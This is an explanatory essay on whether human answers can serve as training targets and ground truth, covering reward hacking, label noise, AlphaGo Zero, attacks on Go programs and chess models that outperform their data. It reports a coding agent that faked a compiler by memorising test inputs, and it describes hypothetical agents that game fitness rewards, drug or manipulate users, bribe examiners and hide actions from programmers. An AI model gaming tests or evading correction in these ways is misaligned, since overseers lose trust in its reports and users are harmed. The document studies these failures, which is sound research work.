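# Human-level performance as a training target for AI, and why human data is not ground truth

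## Training targets, human answers and right answers

Developers train an AI system by running it on a very large number of examples, comparing each output with a standard, and adjusting the system so that its next output comes closer to that standard. The standard usually comes from people, as text they wrote, answers they gave, or opinions they expressed about the system's work. Afterwards, developers often ask whether the system has reached "human level", the score that people get on the same task. Both practices rely on human answers, which are often excellent evidence about the right answer but can be wrong.

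The training target is what the designers want the system to get right, such as finding the disease in an X-ray. The training signal is the data or score used to train the system, such as one radiologist's opinion of that X-ray. The two can be the same in a board game, because the rules determine who won, but in most other work they differ somewhat.

### Four kinds of signal

A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task. A phone keyboard can suggest the next word because its makers trained it on sentences that people typed, and the large language models behind chatbots start with much the same training, on far more text. Imitation learning means training a system to give the output that a person would have given. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton, a computer scientist who thinks little of the method, describes what a system learns from such data as "here's a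 situation, and here's what a person did".

A label is a person's answer to a question about an item. For example, a factory worker produces labels by marking each phone in a set of photographs as "scratched" or "not scratched". A rating is a person's judgement of how good an output is, such as a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply, or of which of two outputs is better. Collecting ratings takes time and money, so developers often train a second system, the reward model, to predict them and use it to score outputs in place of the raters.

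An outcome signal is a score based on what happened. Andrew Ng points out in *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018) that nobody can label each customer with the ideal book, but an online bookshop can show people books and see what they buy. Developers usually use ratings and outcomes for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system tries things, and training strengthens whatever raises a score called the reward.

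People can report outcomes as well as give ratings. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) contrast an expert who judges a proposed cake recipe with a user who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty. Both give opinions, but only the user's opinion depends on how the cake turned out. Silver and Sutton class the user's report, along with heart rates and exam results, as a "grounded" reward.

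### Raising the score without serving the target

Book sales only roughly measure what readers want from recommendations, because people buy books they never open. A system strongly optimized for sales will find ways to increase them without giving readers what they want. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that does not serve the target. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a well-known example from 2016, a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess. The robot would earn the full reward by closing its cameras.

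Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They proved that this condition is almost impossible to meet. If the system may act in any way, including at random, one of the two rewards must be constant, which makes it useless for training. The theorem concerns what could happen, and does not establish how often systems learn to cheat in ordinary training.

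Recent evidence from programming suggests that AI systems often pass tests without fully doing what the tests are meant to check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked features one at a time. A hidden set of tests then checked the same features in combination. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were often much lower, and the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. *SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad, since a program can also fail the hidden tests because of honest bugs. Still, the results show that using outcomes such as test results instead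 of human opinion removes the error that comes from flattering a rater, but can leave the training signal as far from the target as before.

### What "human level" can mean

Ng's textbook gives an invented example about reading X-rays. An untrained person errs on 15% of the images, a junior doctor on 10%, an experienced doctor on 5%, and a small team of doctors who debate each image on 2%. Any of these could be called "human-level performance". Ng picks 2% because he wants to estimate the lowest error anyone could reach, and the team's result shows that it is 2% or less. The choice hardly matters while a system errs on 40% of the images, but at 10% it determines whether the developers think they have finished.

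Evaluators choose very different human comparison groups. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and distinguish a system that beats the sample's median member from one at the 99th percentile. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing AI experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task after each had spent 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field, and used the best attempt for comparison. The word "expert" therefore tells readers little on its own. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part and what they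 were experts in. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that many comparisons rest on whoever was easy to recruit.

Human scores also depend on the test conditions, even when the people stay the same. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, asked people 960 questions about pictures. Participants who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question got 67% right. When they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked, they got 81%, and on one of the ten benchmarks the difference was 24 points. Of 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the 67% score and 6 beat the 81% score. The higher score is still not the upper limit of human ability, because participants could not zoom in on small details. Kang and colleagues also checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks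 of this kind. Fifty-two gave no human score, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants.

Developers call the answers they treat as correct the "ground truth", whether or not they are correct. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), people's answers matched the benchmarks' answer keys only 69.7% of the time, averaged over nine tests. A system that always matched those keys would score about 30 points higher than people, even if the people were right and the keys were wrong.

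### Low human scores and unclear questions

What should a developer make of a human score of 70%? It is tempting to see an easy record to beat. In Ng's letter *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, he argues for looking at the labels first. If the people who wrote the key and the people who sat the test looked at the same pictures, a score well below 100% just means that they answered differently, and often they did so because nobody had told them where to draw the line. All of his phone inspectors might ignore scratches under 1 mm and report those over 3 mm, while disagreeing about everything in between. A rule that scratches count from 1.5 mm upwards would raise the human score and give the system better data to learn from. (Ng makes an exception for cases where the key rests on something more than the picture, such as a biopsy.)

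Trying to beat human-level performance can produce a system that scores higher without being more accurate in any way that matters, as Ng observes in *Data-Centric AI Development*. If 70% of transcribers write a hesitation as "um" and 30% write "erm", two transcribers picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A system that always writes "um" agrees with a random transcriber 70% of the time, so it beats human level just by always using the more common spelling.

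Measurements on real data fit Ng's account. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2026) had people redo tasks from a widely used language benchmark. When sorting short texts by emotion, people scored 45.8% against the answer key and agreed only moderately with each other. On Arabic sentiment, a better-defined task, they scored 95%. The samples were small, with one or two annotators per task. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski compared each annotator of another set of emotion labels with the group's consensus. Most matched it badly. A language model trained on the consensus scored only 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet it beat 87% of the annotators.

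Ng's remedy of setting a rule makes labels consistent, but they can still be wrong. If the factory can decide for itself which scratches matter, its 1.5 mm threshold is right by definition. But if the target is to predict which phones customers will return, and customers return phones with 1.2 mm scratches, inspectors who used to disagree about those phones will now all label them wrongly.

### Wrong keys and majority votes

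If the answer key to a 100-question test is wrong on 10 questions, a system that answers every question correctly scores 90. A system that copies the key scores 100 with 90 right answers. A third system that repeats the key's 10 errors and makes 10 more elsewhere also scores 90, the same as the perfect system, although only 80 of its answers are right. Real answer keys, including those of well-known image and text benchmarks, contain errors like these.

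Errors get into answer keys in various ways, and carelessness is only one. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a popular data set of mushrooms compiled from a field guide. The compilers labeled every mushroom of unknown edibility "poisonous", a sensible choice for someone picking mushrooms, but kept no record of which ones those were. A system that scores 100% on the data has learned to repeat these cautious labels along with the facts. Högberg and colleagues conclude that people construct every ground truth. That is a fair description of answer keys, but whether a mushroom is poisonous doesn't depend on how the compilers labeled it.

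The usual defence against bad labels is to ask several people and take the majority answer. Suppose three labellers answer yes-or-no questions and each errs 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them slip on the same question:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

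So the majority errs 10.4% of the time, about half as often as each labeller alone. Now suppose the same questions mislead all three labellers into the same wrong answers. With these shared errors, the majority errs 20% of the time, as often as one labeller would, and adding a hundred more labellers who make the same errors would not lower that rate.

Shared errors also make labellers look reliable. In this example, labellers with independent errors agree with each other 68% of the time, while those with identical errors always agree. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives an upper bound on labellers' accuracy that can be estimated without the true answers. The average labeller's accuracy is at most approximately the square root of the average agreement between pairs of labellers. Agreement of 68% gives a bound of about 82%, close to the true accuracy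 of 80%. A model that matches the majority more often than this bound is probably better than the average labeller, provided the model tends to be right where the majority is wrong. A model that has learned the majority's mistakes doesn't meet that condition. If the labellers all make the same errors, the bound rises to 100% and no model can exceed it.

### A limit on learning and a limit on measurement

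Human answers might limit what a system can learn, so that it never gets better than the people it learned from. They might also limit what its makers can measure, so that it gets better and nobody can tell. The perfect answerer in the example above illustrates the second limit, because it has nothing left to learn and still scores 90. Either limit can occur without the other. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing itself, and its makers could follow its progress past every human player because counting wins requires no expert opinion.

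Without such a scoreboard, measurement gets harder as systems improve. A test question best separates two systems when it is near the limit of what they can do, because both will answer much easier questions correctly. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model this effect and conclude that useful questions must come from an ever smaller and more expensive group of experts. They assume that the cost rises steeply. The problem should be less severe wherever a program can check an answer that no expert could have written.

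How much label errors limit learning depends heavily on the kind of error. If labels are wrong at random 20% of the time, a system that sees enough similar items can learn the most common answer for each kind and be right nearly always, well above the 80% of its teachers. Ng notes that with a million examples a system can average over inconsistent labels. In his scratch example, the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of examples, compared with 1/m for consistent labels. Random errors therefore make learning slower and mean that more examples are needed. Shared errors are worse, because adding more labels with the same mistake only reinforces it. Xu and colleagues cite a much older case of a model outperforming the people it learned from. In 1970 Goldberg reported that a simple statistical model built to mimic experts' predictions could predict new cases better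 than the experts did.

The strong form of the argument against human answers as a training objective is that human signals limit what the learner can achieve. Silver and Sutton write that relying on human prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", because a system cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They add that a system trained on the thoughts of people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it. In Patel's interview, Sutton goes further and argues that language models have no ground truth, because nothing in their training defines the right thing to say.

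There are decent replies to this argument. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) observes that these models learn from far more text than any one person reads, and that training on ratings can reward an answer that no rater could have written. Patel told Sutton that imitation gives a system a good starting point for learning by experience, and said that gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad showed this. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because there is a proof to find. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that there is no human data above human level, but argues that reinforcement learning can already produce better data than any person would supply. This explains how a system could keep improving, but it concedes much of Silver and Sutton's point about where the improvement has to come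 from.

The weak form holds that human signals are fallible evidence about the target, and that developers should check them against something better when they can. This is hard to deny, but how much it matters depends on how often people are wrong and whether they make the same mistakes. The strong form is easier to refute. If it allows no exceptions, one system that learns from human signals alone and outperforms the people who supplied them is enough to disprove it. Silver and Sutton's version includes the word "usually", which allows a few exceptions. The cases that follow, beginning with Go, test both forms.

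## Go: copying experts or playing to win

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules determine the winner, but not which move is best in the middle of a game. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves. No computer can check every continuation, so a program has to learn which moves are worth considering. It can learn from experts' games or from the results of its own, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried both between 2015 and 2017.

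### Expert moves first

The first AlphaGo began by imitating human players. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to predict the human player's next move in 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, where people play each other online. The network predicted 57.0% of moves correctly on positions it had not seen before, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other research group. Prediction was a useful objective at this stage because small gains in accuracy brought large gains in playing strength.

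Silver and colleagues then changed the objective from imitating experts to winning. They copied the network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and adjusted it to make winning more likely. The retrained network beat the imitator in more than 80% of their games, with both choosing moves without looking ahead.

Imitation still had one advantage in real matches, where AlphaGo looks ahead and needs a network to suggest moves to explore. The network trained on human moves did this better than the network that had beaten it. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a varied handful of promising moves, while training to win had narrowed the other network's choices to a single move. The version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 therefore used the network trained on human moves to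 choose which moves to explore.

AlphaGo learned to judge who was ahead from self-play games. A network trained on the KGS games instead mostly memorised who had won them, and its error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so 30 million positions amount to far fewer independent examples. Silver and colleagues then trained a network on 30 million new positions, each from a different self-play game, and its error was almost the same on the training positions (0.226) as on new ones (0.234).

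### Self-play alone

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained a program, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. It started with only the rules and played random moves at first. Its single neural network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and a value v between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player to move will win.

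Before each move in training, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play forward from the current position. At every step it picks the move a with the highest total of Q(a), the average value found so far beyond that move, plus a bonus that grows with

P(a) / (1 + N(a))

where P(a) is the network's probability for the move and N(a) is the number of earlier visits to it. The bonus sends the search first to moves that the network rates highly, then fades, so a move that keeps leading to bad positions gets fewer visits. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for every move along the way.

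The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network would pick alone, so the network can learn from it. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on that move. The search's probability for the move, π, is then 50%, and training pushes the network's 10% towards that figure. The next search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves. The search takes over the role that human players had in the first AlphaGo, except that the search improves as the network does.

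The result of the game provides the other half of the training. After a game ends, the program labels each position with z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here (z − v)² penalises a bad forecast of the winner. If the network gave v = 0.6 and the player won, the penalty is 0.16; if the player lost, it is 2.56. The sum over moves pulls the network's probabilities p towards the search's probabilities π, and c‖θ‖² keeps the parameters small, which discourages memorising. Because the search uses the network's own values, a program trained without z would learn mostly from its own estimates.

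People still had to provide the rules, the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected, and a way to score finished games. Under human conventions, the score is not well defined if play stops before the borders between territories are settled. Silver and colleagues therefore trained the program with a convention that always gives a score, then played the matches under Chinese rules, so even in Go the training signal differed slightly from the target.

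### One network, two teachers

To find out what self-play added to AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict moves from KGS games. After three days of training, it predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate set of professional games, while AlphaGo Zero's network predicted only 49.0% after three days of self-play. Yet the self-taught player was already beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training, so ranking the two by agreement with professionals would have put the weaker player first.

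The self-taught network also predicted the winners of those professional games better than the human-trained one, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (These figures come from the paper's results table; one sentence in its text reverses them.) This comparison is a little unfair to the human-trained network, which was trained with only a hundredth of the usual weight on predicting the winner, to stop it memorising results.

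The experiment compared two complete ways of training the same architecture, so it doesn't isolate the harm done by human mistakes. The KGS games came from amateurs, and the experiment doesn't show how well a network would play after copying an equal number of professional games. The self-taught network also learned from far more positions. It played 4.9 million games in three days, which at 150 moves each makes roughly 700 million positions, compared with the 30 million that the first AlphaGo learned from. An advocate of self-play can fairly answer that this is the method's whole attraction, since a program can produce as many games as it needs and their quality keeps rising.

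Human moves were still useful evidence of good play. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, matched professionals' moves 51.3% of the time, slightly more than the weaker three-day version. During self-play the program rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals commonly use. After 47 hours it played one of these, the "3-3 invasion", most often, and it later switched to a variation that professionals had not known. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn among their first lessons, much later in training.

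### Matches and ratings

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, and won all 100. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48. A larger version trained for 40 days then beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest program until then, by 89 games to 11.

Silver and colleagues also rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. They included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo come out unrealistically high.

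| Program | Human moves in training? | Elo rating | Result against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 5,185 | None reported |

The 100–0 score is weaker evidence against human data than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new network designs on the same self-play games, the new design was about 1,200 Elo points stronger. That is most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero, although the two figures come from different tests.

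AlphaGo Master is more informative because it had the same network design, learning method and search as AlphaGo Zero, but began training with human moves. It still beat the best professionals 60 times in a row. Its rating was 327 points below AlphaGo Zero's, which corresponds to losing about 87% of games between them, close to the 89% it actually lost. Some of that gap may be due to Master's hand-designed board features and quick simulated playouts, which AlphaGo Zero did not use. Since Master surpassed human players despite its human start, the limit in Go seems to come much more from keeping human moves as the objective than from starting with them.

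### Teaching grandmasters

DeepMind next used the same method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi in a program called AlphaZero. Silver and Sutton write that its new strategies changed how people play. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn such ideas deliberately. They looked inside AlphaZero's chess network for patterns of activity that corresponded to a way of choosing moves. They kept those that a second network could learn from examples and that were poorly represented in human games, then found chess positions that illustrated each one.

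Four top grandmasters first tried to solve some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations in others, and finally attempted a new set. All four did better on the new set than on the first. With only four players, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with an unusual type of puzzle. But the result suggests that people can learn at least some of what AlphaZero found beyond human play by studying examples.

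The study treated AlphaZero's choices as ground truth and counted a grandmaster's answer as correct when it matched them. But a program that beats every human player can still be wrong.

### Losing to odd strategies

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) showed that a superhuman Go program can have serious weaknesses. The team trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available program that learned mainly through self-play and is far stronger than any person. The new program had access to KataGo's network during training. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it didn't play Go well and ordinary amateurs could beat it.

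An early version of the attack exploited the computer scoring rules by getting KataGo to stop playing before its territory was secure, which Go players could reasonably call a technicality. The later "cyclic" attack wins by capturing stones. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then quietly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses all of it. People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without a computer's help during play.

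Fixing the weakness has been difficult. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the cyclic position, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its network with a different design. Some of these stopped known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the cyclic position.

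KataGo had this weakness because it trained against an opponent much like itself, which rarely built these rings. The result of each self-play game was correct, and the attacker that exposed the weakness had also learned by trial and error from wins and losses, so the weakness isn't evidence that human data is better. A correct outcome signal only teaches a system about the situations it gets into, and for Go programs, someone had to search for the others deliberately.

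### Judging before or after the consequences

Silver and Sutton want to extend the lesson of AlphaGo Zero beyond games. They argue that self-play systems never spread to everyday work because the world lacks the single, exact reward that a game has. Language models could handle a huge range of tasks by learning from people, but they lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton propose combining the two strengths in agents that act over months or years and learn from what happens.

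As in the cake example, they distinguish signals by when the judgement is made. An expert who approves an exercise plan before anyone has tried it is prejudging it, and in their view relying on such approval limits how well the AI can perform. A user who follows the plan and reports how tired they feel is describing its effect, which counts as experience.

Prejudging a Go system's moves could penalise good ones. If professionals had scored AlphaGo Zero's moves by whether they would have played them, they would have marked down its new corner variation, however many games it won. But raters can often recognise a good move they couldn't have found themselves, so a system trained on human ratings should be able to play better than one trained to copy human moves.

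Judging before the outcome is known also can't be the whole problem, because AlphaGo Zero does it constantly. Every value v is a guess about an unfinished game. These guesses do no lasting harm because training corrects them once the game's result is known. An expert's predictions could be used and corrected in the same way, so the concern is with judgements that are never checked.

Outside games, checking whether an action worked is slow. AlphaGo Zero got the results of 4.9 million games in three days, while a person trying to get fit by summer provides one result after months. Silver and Sutton accept that real-world trials take time, and say this might slow AI's self-improvement. People's reports of consequences can also be incomplete. Someone who takes a painkiller can report that their headache has gone without knowing that the drug is slowly damaging their stomach.

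### Ineffable Intelligence

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, to pursue the idea. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised it. This was Europe's largest seed round (a new company's first major investment). Sovereign AI, a British government fund, also invested. The company's stated mission is to create "a superlearner that discovers all knowledge from its own experience".

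Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a system with no pre-training, the stage in which language models learn from human text. They write for Sequoia, one of the two lead investors, so they have an interest in making the plan sound bold. The system would rely less on human data than AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's example of learning from experience in mathematics, which began with about a hundred thousand human proofs. AlphaGo Master suggests that starting from human data need not be much of a handicap. Random play in Go always produces a winner, but an agent acting at random in the world could wait a very long time for its first useful reward.

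In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had added six people with the title of cofounder, four of them from Google DeepMind. Three of those four had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. The company confirmed the hires to Kahn (2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*) but declined to say more. Investors have clearly relied on Silver's record in games, but their investment is not evidence that the approach works elsewhere.

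### Rewards that get hacked

A Go program can't change the rules so that a loss counts as a win, but an agent acting in the world may be able to do something very similar. This is Steven Byrnes's main objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Byrnes, who researches how to make reinforcement learning agents safe, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably learn mostly by reinforcement, but disagrees with them about what such an AI would try to do.

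Silver and Sutton suggest that a user who asks for help with fitness could get an agent whose reward combines heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Byrnes lists ways the agent could cheat. If the reward counts steps registered by a wearable tracker, the agent can strap the tracker to a paint shaker. It can drug the user to increase sleep, or force them to exercise and stop them from switching it off. An agent meant to teach someone Spanish could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam. Byrnes is describing an agent that is very good at planning and has no concern for people beyond its reward, and these plans would be absurd for a present-day fitness app.

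As a remedy, Silver and Sutton propose a second learning process that would adjust the reward according to the user's feedback, so that an agent with a bad mixture of goals gets a better one when people show signs of distress. They call this "bi-level optimisation" because the top level optimises user satisfaction and the lower level optimises measurements such as heart rate. They think it would often let people correct a badly chosen reward before it did serious damage, though they say it would not guarantee perfect alignment.

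Byrnes replies that a clever method of choosing between mixtures of measurements doesn't help if every available mixture rewards something dangerous. Byrnes also argues that if the user's feedback is part of what the agent maximises, the agent can pressure or manipulate the user into giving more favourable reports.

The remedy should work for the paint shaker. The user sees the step count rise while they sit on the sofa and complains, and the system gives less weight to steps. But if the agent persuades the user that they are getting fitter when they are not, the user is satisfied, so the top-level signal is positive and nothing above it can correct the mistake. The second level can correct cheating that the user notices and dislikes, but the final check is still the user's own beliefs. For harms that people can't perceive, this brings back the problem of fallible human judgement that Silver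 and Sutton wanted to escape.

In the first reply, Byrnes claims more than the examples prove. Imagining a way to cheat on each reward doesn't show that every combination would lead to dangerous behaviour, and much depends on what the agent can do. An app that can only send messages, for example, can't drug anyone. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues gives Byrnes some support, but it covers only what could happen.

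The two sides disagree less about current systems than the tone of the argument suggests. Byrnes expects the ordinary cycle of training an agent, seeing what goes wrong and changing the reward to keep working for some time, but to fail once an agent can foresee that its programmers will correct it and plan to avoid this, for instance by hiding what it is doing. Nobody can test that prediction on Go programs, which can only place stones. In a comment under the post, Byrnes even expected AI companies to fix the dishonesty of 2025's reasoning models soon and without new ideas. That looks too optimistic, because the fake compiler in *SpecBench* dates from 2026 and comes from a field where programmers can inspect everything an agent writes.

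One way to block such cheating is to reward an agent only for plans that a person approves in advance, as a DeepMind method called MONA does. This uses prejudgement again, this time for safety, and gives up some of the surprising strategies that Silver and Sutton hope for. Byrnes finds it too limiting. He thinks there is probably a reward that would make a powerful agent care about people, but he has not found one.

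## Chess: a model that beats the players it copied

A model trained only to predict people's chess moves can play better than the best of those people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on games by players rated no higher than 1000, on a scale that runs from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals. The model learned to play at close to 1500. They call it transcendence when a model outperforms every expert who supplied its training data. The result is a counterexample to the strong form of the argument, which implies that a model can surpass human players only by learning from something other than their moves, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go by learning from wins.

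### Sampling gives average play

The formal definition starts with k experts. Given an input x, such as a chess position, expert i gives the answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). Each answer earns a reward, and R(f) is the average reward on the test questions for someone who answers according to f. A model f̂ trained on the experts' answers transcends them if

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

so the model has to beat the best expert's average, which is harder than beating a typical expert.

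Zhang and colleagues assume that every expert is equally likely to answer any given question, that there is unlimited training data, and that the model can represent any pattern in it. Imitation learning then makes the model's probabilities equal to the average of the experts' probabilities:

f̂(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

If one player chooses a certain move 80% of the time and another chooses it 40% of the time, the model gives it a probability of 60%. If the model samples, meaning that it picks moves at random according to these probabilities, its reward is exactly the average of the experts' rewards. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so a model that samples never beats its best expert (Proposition 1). More data or a larger network wouldn't change this, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and network size.

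### Choosing the most probable move

A setting called the temperature, τ, can adjust a model's learned probabilities to make its choice of move more or less random. Usually, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature close to 0 makes the model choose its most probable move almost every time.

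Take a position with four legal moves, one of which is best, and a player who knows the best move but plays at random 40% of the time. A random choice lands on the best move a quarter of the time, so the player finds it with probability

0.6 + 0.4 × ¼ = 0.7

and plays each of the other moves with probability 0.1. A model that copies this player and samples is also right 70% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it is right 94% of the time (0.49 out of 0.49 + 3 × 0.01), and if it always takes the top move it is right 100% of the time. Proposition 3 extends this to any single expert who mixes perfect answers with random ones, as long as some of the answers aren't random. According to Proposition 2, taking the top move beats the best expert exactly when every temperature below some threshold does so too, which means that the temperature only has to be low and need not be zero.

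Proposition 4 covers experts who are good at different things. Suppose one player is perfect in openings and plays at random in endgames, another does the reverse, and the test has equal numbers of opening and endgame positions. If every position has four legal moves, each player scores 62.5%. In every position the model gives the best move a probability of (1 + 0.25)/2 = 62.5% and each of the others 12.5%, so always choosing the most probable move scores 100%. This method still scores 100% with ten such players, each perfect in only one of ten kinds of position. Each player scores 32.5%, but the best move only has to be more probable than each alternative, and it has a probability of 32.5% against 22.5% for each of the others.

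Voting fails when most of the experts make the same mistake. If a tempting bad move has a probability of 0.55, a model that samples will pick the best move at most 45% of the time, but a model that always takes the most likely move will be wrong every time. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the most likely move more often, which helps only if that move is good.

Real players do share mistakes. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine models trained on players at different levels, from 1100 to 1900. In one position, the models predict that players will choose a tempting but wrong pawn move until they are rated about 1500. Even when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. Yet every Maia model plays above the level it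 trained on. Anderson and colleagues compare playing the 1100 version to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out. The model still makes the mistakes those players share, but avoiding their individual ones is enough to make it stronger than them over a whole game.

### From 1000 to about 1500

Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website. They made three training sets by leaving out players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500. They trained a network with 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on each set to predict the next character in the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models received no picture of the board, no rules and no player ratings. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

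Each model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Zhang and colleagues had rated those levels in games against Maia on Lichess. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500 (elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the 1000 model). On the Elo scale, a player with a 450-point lead scores about 93% against the weaker player. Neither model surpassed its training data without a low temperature, as Proposition 1 predicts. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass its data at any temperature.

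To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games that the 1000 model played against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. For each move, they compared the model's low-temperature choice with 100 moves sampled at the normal temperature, using Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning. Lowering the temperature raised the average chance only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions it raised the chance by more than 5 percentage points. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from a few positions where a blunder would sharply reduce the chance of winning. At low temperature, the model chose Stockfish's top-ranked move only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

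Avoiding occasional blunders can matter a lot over a whole game. A player who blunders on one move in 20 has only a 13% chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder. If the rate falls to one in 100, the chance is 67%.

The experiment refutes the strong form if that form allows no exceptions. The ratings aren't perfectly comparable, because the players' ratings come from games against other people and the model's comes from games against a program, but the 450-point gap is large enough to allow for a lot of error in the comparison.

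### Why better players didn't produce a better model

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of diversity in its training data. They looked at positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of each training set and measured how evenly the players' choices were spread over the legal moves. The choices were most varied in the 1000 set and least in the 1500 set. On this account, a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player mostly in lacking knowledge. A simulation with five artificial labellers supports the general idea, because the model beat the best labeller only when the labellers' errors differed enough and the temperature was low.

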